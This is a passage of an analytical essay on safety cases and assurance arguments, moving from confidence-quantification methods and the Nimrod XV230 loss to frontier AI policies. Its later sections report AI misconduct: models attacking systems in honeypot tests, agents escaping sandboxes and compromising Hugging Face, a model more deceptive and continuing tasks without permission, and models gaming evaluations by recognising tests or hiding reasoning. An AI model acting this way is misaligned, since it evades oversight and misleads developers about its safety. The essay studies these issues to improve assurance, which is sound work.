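The engineers may leave negligible doubts in the case, and also minor ones if they keep the number under control. They record both kinds but ignore them when judging whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this sounds odd, because the ignored doubts are the ones that might reveal a fault. In practice, "no doubt could change the verdict" therefore means "no doubt above the threshold remains". This threshold works much like Gardiner's for disregarding remote possibilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby currently let experts decide where to set it.

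When the case is finished, the assessor writes a *sentencing statement*, giving her verdict and explaining how she reached it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that she describe which doubts she explored and what evidence could have proved the claim wrong. An assessor who had never asked about the chips would find it hard to write this honestly.

### Can anyone calculate how much confidence a case deserves?

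A regulator comparing two safety cases might like a number for how much confidence each deserves. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Some use *Bayesian networks*, in which the analyst specifies how the probability of each claim depends on the claims below it. Others use *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which lets the analyst leave part of her belief uncommitted when she has little evidence either way.

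*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA, 2016) tested twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway changed some details in the inventors' published examples and, according to Rushby, showed that all twelve techniques could give implausible results. They also complained that inventors rarely test their methods by experiment or against history, and instead present one example in which the answer looks reasonable.

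A plausible formula can give a misleading result. Suppose a method averages an engineer's confidence in ten subclaims, one of which is that the chips will not kill anyone. If she is certain of the other nine but has no grounds for that one, the average is still a respectable 0.9.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, try to avoid such mistakes by matching each calculation to the type of reasoning. They treat subclaims that must all be true differently from subclaims of which one is enough, and both differently from several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Their method uses *Subjective Logic*, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. After *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual rule gives

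> belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With eight favourable observations and none against, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. The method therefore distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence, whereas a probability of 0.5 could represent either.

Herd and colleagues apply this to a small argument with seven claims and three pieces of evidence. Even when they assume complete belief in the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because they allow some uncertainty in each step of reasoning. With weaker evidence it falls to 0.74. Both results depend on the figures they chose for the steps, and Herd and colleagues say that practitioners still need a good way to choose these figures.

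They also admit that parts of the method assume the pieces of evidence are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the pump's supplier provides ten certificates that its chips are genuine. If each counts as a separate observation, belief is 10/12, or about 0.83. If all ten copy the result of one inspection, belief should be 1/3. Someone has to check whether the certificates share a source, because the formula cannot detect this.

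Practitioners have mainly complained that these methods take too much work. Diemert and Weber estimate that for a typical argument of about 350 elements, one method based on Bayesian networks would take 14 hours and one based on Dempster–Shafer theory would take 26. Their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief, would take 13. They calculated these figures by assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine; they did not time anyone at work. The 132 pieces of evidence account for 11 of Certus's 13 hours, so if each took an hour to assess, the total would be about 134 hours. The estimate also assumes that the user can rely on default settings for four steps in five. In the worst case, Certus would require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

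None of this answers Graydon and Holloway, because a quick calculation can still give the wrong answer. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid part of the problem by calculating probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound, so that a good average cannot mask a missing subclaim. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about the software for Assurance 2.0, says that users apply the numbers to find weak parts of an argument, compare levels of assurance and assess the remaining risks, but not to make the overall decision. This limit seems sensible, because nobody has shown that the methods are accurate.

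### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

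BAE Systems and a team from the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates the work to 2001–2005 and puts the cost at £400,000. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified".

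BAE Systems had therefore dealt with at most 30 per cent of the hazards on its own list, a Baconian probability of no more than 30 out of 100. The Review also found many mistakes in the rest of the work. Under Assurance 2.0, any one open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported until somebody resolved it or showed that it was minor.

The hazard list was also incomplete. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the safety case "missed the key dangers". A team could have closed every hazard on the list and still missed the one that destroyed the aircraft, and a count of closed hazards would not have revealed the omission. Rushby's criterion would at least have required a separate claim that the list was complete, but it is hard to see what evidence could have supported it when most of the known hazards still needed attention.

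The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record is evidence that fatal fires were not frequent, but it is poor evidence that leaking fuel could never reach a hot pipe, because a fault can be rare enough to stay hidden for decades. The assumption also made the safety case pointless as a check, since people who had already accepted the top claim because of the flying record had no reason to let an open hazard change their minds. The Review found that writing the case became a "tickbox" exercise.

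In November 2004, while the work was under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review thought this should have been a "wake up call". Anyone applying Rushby's criterion would have had to ask whether the rupture was new information that changed the verdict.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Rushby could therefore reply, as he does about Fukushima and the 737 Max, that the people involved failed to follow good practice and that his account of assurance remains sound. But the Nimrod's safety case already had an independent adviser, and the people who wrote it did not need a theory of defeaters to see that most of the hazards were unresolved. A stricter criterion would have helped only if someone with the power to ground the aircraft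 had applied it.

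## What standard do developers of frontier AI apply?

The Nimrod kept flying although most of the hazards on its list were unresolved. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop *frontier* AI (the most capable general-purpose models), have adopted a rule that should prevent this. If they cannot rule out that a model has a certain dangerous ability, they take precautions as if it does. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat the model as harmless, but it covers only what a model can do. The companies apply a looser standard when they claim that their precautions are good enough, and they are only beginning to write down the arguments for such claims.

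### Precautions unless danger is excluded

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and set a level of protection for each. A model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make the model harder to misuse and steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the requirement also applies when the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

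A company could take precautions only once it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or it could take them until it has shown that the ability is absent. These policies differ only for models that are neither clearly dangerous nor clearly harmless. If evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the ability, only the second, stricter policy requires precautions. An engineer who followed the stricter policy would X-ray every chip until she could vouch for the supplier. That policy makes sense whenever precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

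Anthropic applied the rule to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out, so it switched them on and kept the option of removing them later. It also observed that evaluators take longer to determine a model's status as the model gets closer to a threshold. Without the rule, a model would go without the protections during this delay, just when it was becoming more likely to be dangerous.

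Anthropic uses "cannot rule out" in a fallibilist sense. It determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4, so it accepts fallible evidence as enough to exclude a danger. An infallibilist could never rule out any ability and would have to give every model the strongest protections. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" resembles safe indication, because the model has to be far enough under the threshold that the verdict could not easily be wrong. But someone has to decide how far is enough, and a company that accepts a small margin can rule out many dangers.

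### The same words about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

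OpenAI's wording then became firmer. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that it was (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser.

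OpenAI had therefore been taking precautions for 25 days when it concluded that Astra needed them. This counts in favour of the rule, though one case does not show how often such precautions turn out to be necessary.

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, any claim that it is safe to release has to rest on its safeguards. OpenAI does not require itself to rule out the failure of those safeguards. It believes that Astra's "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic likewise believed that its ASL-3 measures were robust, although testers had found a few potentially effective *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Anthropic fixed those and expected that the first version of its measures would almost certainly not be perfect. A developer that had to rule out every jailbreak could never release a capable model. Even so, companies apply the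 demanding standard only when deciding whether they must add safeguards, and use a looser one when deciding whether they may release the model.

The looser standard leaves room for some attacks to succeed. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, someone who made twenty would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also runs programs that screen for misuse, and it monitors users' accounts. Whether these layers are enough together depends on how often an attack that gets past one also gets past the others.

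### What "no evidence" leaves open

A developer can truthfully say "We found no evidence that the model will attack other systems" even if nobody looked. How far that statement supports a claim about the model itself, such as "We have ruled out that the model will attack other systems", depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if there was any.

Suppose again that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a harmless model always passes the tests. If the tests expose a dangerous model half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 11 per cent. If they expose it 99 times in 100, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent. If nobody runs any tests, it stays at 20 per cent. The developer can truthfully report "no evidence" in all three cases.

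OpenAI's tests of Astra with *honeypots*, decoys that tempt a model to misbehave, are more informative than most. Testers gave models very hard security tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test does not pass every model. But by the rule of three, no attempts in 100 such tests would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent, and no attempts in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. OpenAI also says the figures apply only to its test conditions, in which the usual cyber safeguards were not active.

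The comparison with Sol also has a weakness. A decoy that worked on Sol might not work on a more capable model, and Astra could have left it alone because Astra identified it as a decoy.

### A model that recognises the test

Developers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching would pass safety tests despite being unsafe, so a belief that it is safe, based on those results, fails sensitivity. Such a model is a relevant alternative on most of the accounts of relevance, because developers have reason to take it seriously. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether their models recognise tests and to set "specific blocking thresholds".

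The problem resembles Arvan's model that is honest until a certain date, except that developers can partly measure it. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves half the time when it believes nobody is watching, and never when it recognises a test. The table shows the probability that it passes 100 tests in a row, assuming it recognises each test independently.

| Share of tests it recognises | Probability that it passes all 100 |
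|---|---|
| None | practically zero |
| 90 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 61 per cent |
| All | 100 per cent |

A clean test record is strong evidence that a model isn't just behaving well for tests if it would recognise 90% of them, but weak evidence if it would recognise 99%. Evaluators therefore need a fairly precise estimate of how often the model recognises tests to interpret a result.

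One way to estimate how often a model recognises tests is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. But a low count could mean either that the model rarely notices tests or that it notices them without writing that down. OpenAI notes the same difficulty with cheating in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Training can make models less likely to mention tests if it rewards reasoning that looks innocent, and OpenAI recommends that the automated graders used in training should not see the reasoning.

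### A false claim of isolation

Developers test dangerous abilities inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. In July 2026 this isolation failed at OpenAI, and its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

"The test environment is isolated" is itself a safety claim, and other claims depend on it. A developer may switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, assuming that its actions won't affect anything outside the environment. If that assumption is false, every test that relied on it was more dangerous than the testers thought, much as a single flood disabled several protections at Fukushima Daiichi.

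Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be right, but tests modelled on a known failure provide little evidence about a different one. The company strengthened its isolation in August. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in September another agent got past its internet restrictions and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

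In November OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now also monitors them in most settings and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox to find gaps. Using the strongest models matters because a sandbox that has contained many weak models may still not contain a strong one.

### Seven components at 99.3 per cent

A safety case would at least require a developer to write down a premise such as isolation, so that a reviewer could challenge it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how much confidence such a case could support. It applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to a published template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two supporting subclaims are that the system would not give attackers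 significant help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an *inability* argument, meaning an argument that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the argument with seven components and asked how sure a developer must be of each to be 95 per cent sure of the whole fragment, which would still leave a one in twenty chance that the top claim is false. They found that the developer must be 99.3 per cent sure of each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952) or added up the doubts (1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951). They expect this to be very hard to reach, especially where a component is a judgement about the future, and harder still for the full argument.

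They point out that the result depends on every component being necessary. A second, independent argument for the same claim would make the requirement less strict. For AI models, it is doubtful that the two arguments would be independent, because both are likely to use test results, and a model that recognised when it was being tested would undermine both.

To estimate confidence in each component, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method with a panel of language models instead of experts. In this method, panelists make estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. Anyone can repeat the procedure with models and check the reasoning, which is hard to do with human experts. But a repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate, and models with similar training may share mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also give advice that is more useful for a regulator: people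 from outside the company should search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

They also observe that standards specify how much assurance is enough for cars and aircraft, but not for frontier AI. Each frontier developer has to choose its own figure.

### One chance in 10,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented company, RobotCorp, to show how difficult that choice is. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, meaning harm that costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person.

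The case divides this figure among the possible causes: 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for *scheming*, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal of its own. But the draft allots the entire share for scheming to harm done through the product software, which leaves nothing for harm that a scheming agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The team had not yet decided how to split the share between the two.

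The larger problem is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone can be of meeting it, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues record in their own list of defeaters. Deriving it would require specifying who bears the risk. One company might find the figure acceptable, but if a thousand companies each ran an agent exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would cause unacceptable harm within a year would be about 33 per cent. RobotCorp also could not support the figure by observation. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 7,500 years.

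RobotCorp's case also borrows Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the stealth and the knowledge of its own situation needed to scheme. One open defeater is that a model with such knowledge could recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rate this as serious for an inability argument but inapplicable to the parts of the case about *control*. Those parts assume that the agent may scheme and aim to show that monitoring and the robots' physical limits would prevent harm. The rating seems slightly too generous, because the controls also need testing, and if the agent plays the attacker in those tests, it could make the controls look strong by holding back.

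Another open defeater concerns the claim that the company has identified all the remaining risks. Employees may change how they work in unforeseeable ways once they have the agent, and the team does not think more evidence or better arguments could settle the matter.

The team could not make the case for deploying the agent as first planned. They extended the system to include more controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further controls and evidence. In the trial, the deployment was stopped because the top claim was unsupported, as it should have been. But this was an exercise in which the team tested its own method, with no customers waiting and no competitor about to release a similar product.

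### Safe because nobody found a fault

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), engineers who write safety cases for other industries, make the more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on frontier AI usually presents a system as safe to deploy because its developer has looked for problems and found none. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage of design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for safety. In their view, a safety case should begin when development begins, identify hazards early, and continue until the system goes out of use. If developers write it just before release, it can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

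The Nimrod's safety case is an example of what they fear. But their criticism is harder to act on for AI, because developers do not design a model's abilities part by part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine, but nobody can predict as reliably how a change to the training data will affect a model. Often there is also no correct answer to test the model against, so evaluators compare it with people or older systems, and doing no worse than them is reassuring only if they were safe.

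The case that one version of a model is safe may not hold for the next. In early September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. Later that month, it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests and more likely to continue a task without permission. Customers who build on another company's model may not know when it has changed.

Decisions made during development are still relevant. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could limit a model's dangerous abilities by changing how they train it. Unlike test results, evidence about training does not depend on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. It could therefore supply part of the second, more independent argument that Barrett and colleagues' calculation calls for.

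### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines apply during development and do not cover deployment. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each more capable model brings new complexity.

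Some of the details come from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

- After the team has written its case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case, among them the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the training run.
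- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected training comes into force at once.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

The last of these shifts the burden of proof as "cannot rule out" does, because silence counts against continuing. The plan for new problems applies Rushby's idea after the verdict, since the company has to stop and look if new information could change the answer. The veto gives several people the power that nobody used in the Nimrod's case. But they all work for the company that wants the model, and if they read the same documents, they may all miss the same flaw. thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them.

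By 18 November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. Since it had described full ones as a distant goal seven weeks earlier, the term alone does not tell an outsider how complete the arguments are. Independent assessors may be able to find out. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and complains that their access falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

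- training did not reward such subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it in internal use;
- if they did, their reasoning would give them away.

The claims about tests and internal use are "no evidence" claims. The claim about reasoning could strengthen them, since a lack of visible subversion means little unless subversion would have been visible. That claim is also the hardest of the four to test, because assessors would need examples of models that really were trying to hide what they were doing.

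### Publishing the risk instead

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a promise to stop unless the company could be certain that its AI would be safe. This overstates the rule, since Anthropic had promised only to keep risks below acceptable levels. The company gave up a commitment to stop when it did not meet its own fallible standard, not an impossible demand for certainty. One executive explained that such a promise made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

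In its place, Anthropic publishes safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers, and four further revisions up to July kept these elements. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, the person who led the rewrite welcomes the reports and the outside review, and says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

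One argument for preferring risk reports to safety cases is that their writers are less exposed to the confirmation bias that worries Rushby, because the writer of a risk report can put the chance of a disaster at one in fifty without failing at her task. Feakins and colleagues mention a related objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development.

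Jeffrey wanted scientists to state probabilities and leave the decision to others, and risk reports resemble this. But the company that estimates the risk also decides whether to accept it. Without a threshold fixed in advance, it can publish a worrying figure and carry on. A safety case at least contains a verdict that a critic can show to be wrong. Risk reports and safety cases are compatible, since a regulator could set a limit and use a risk report to check whether the company had met it.

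OpenAI has since proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
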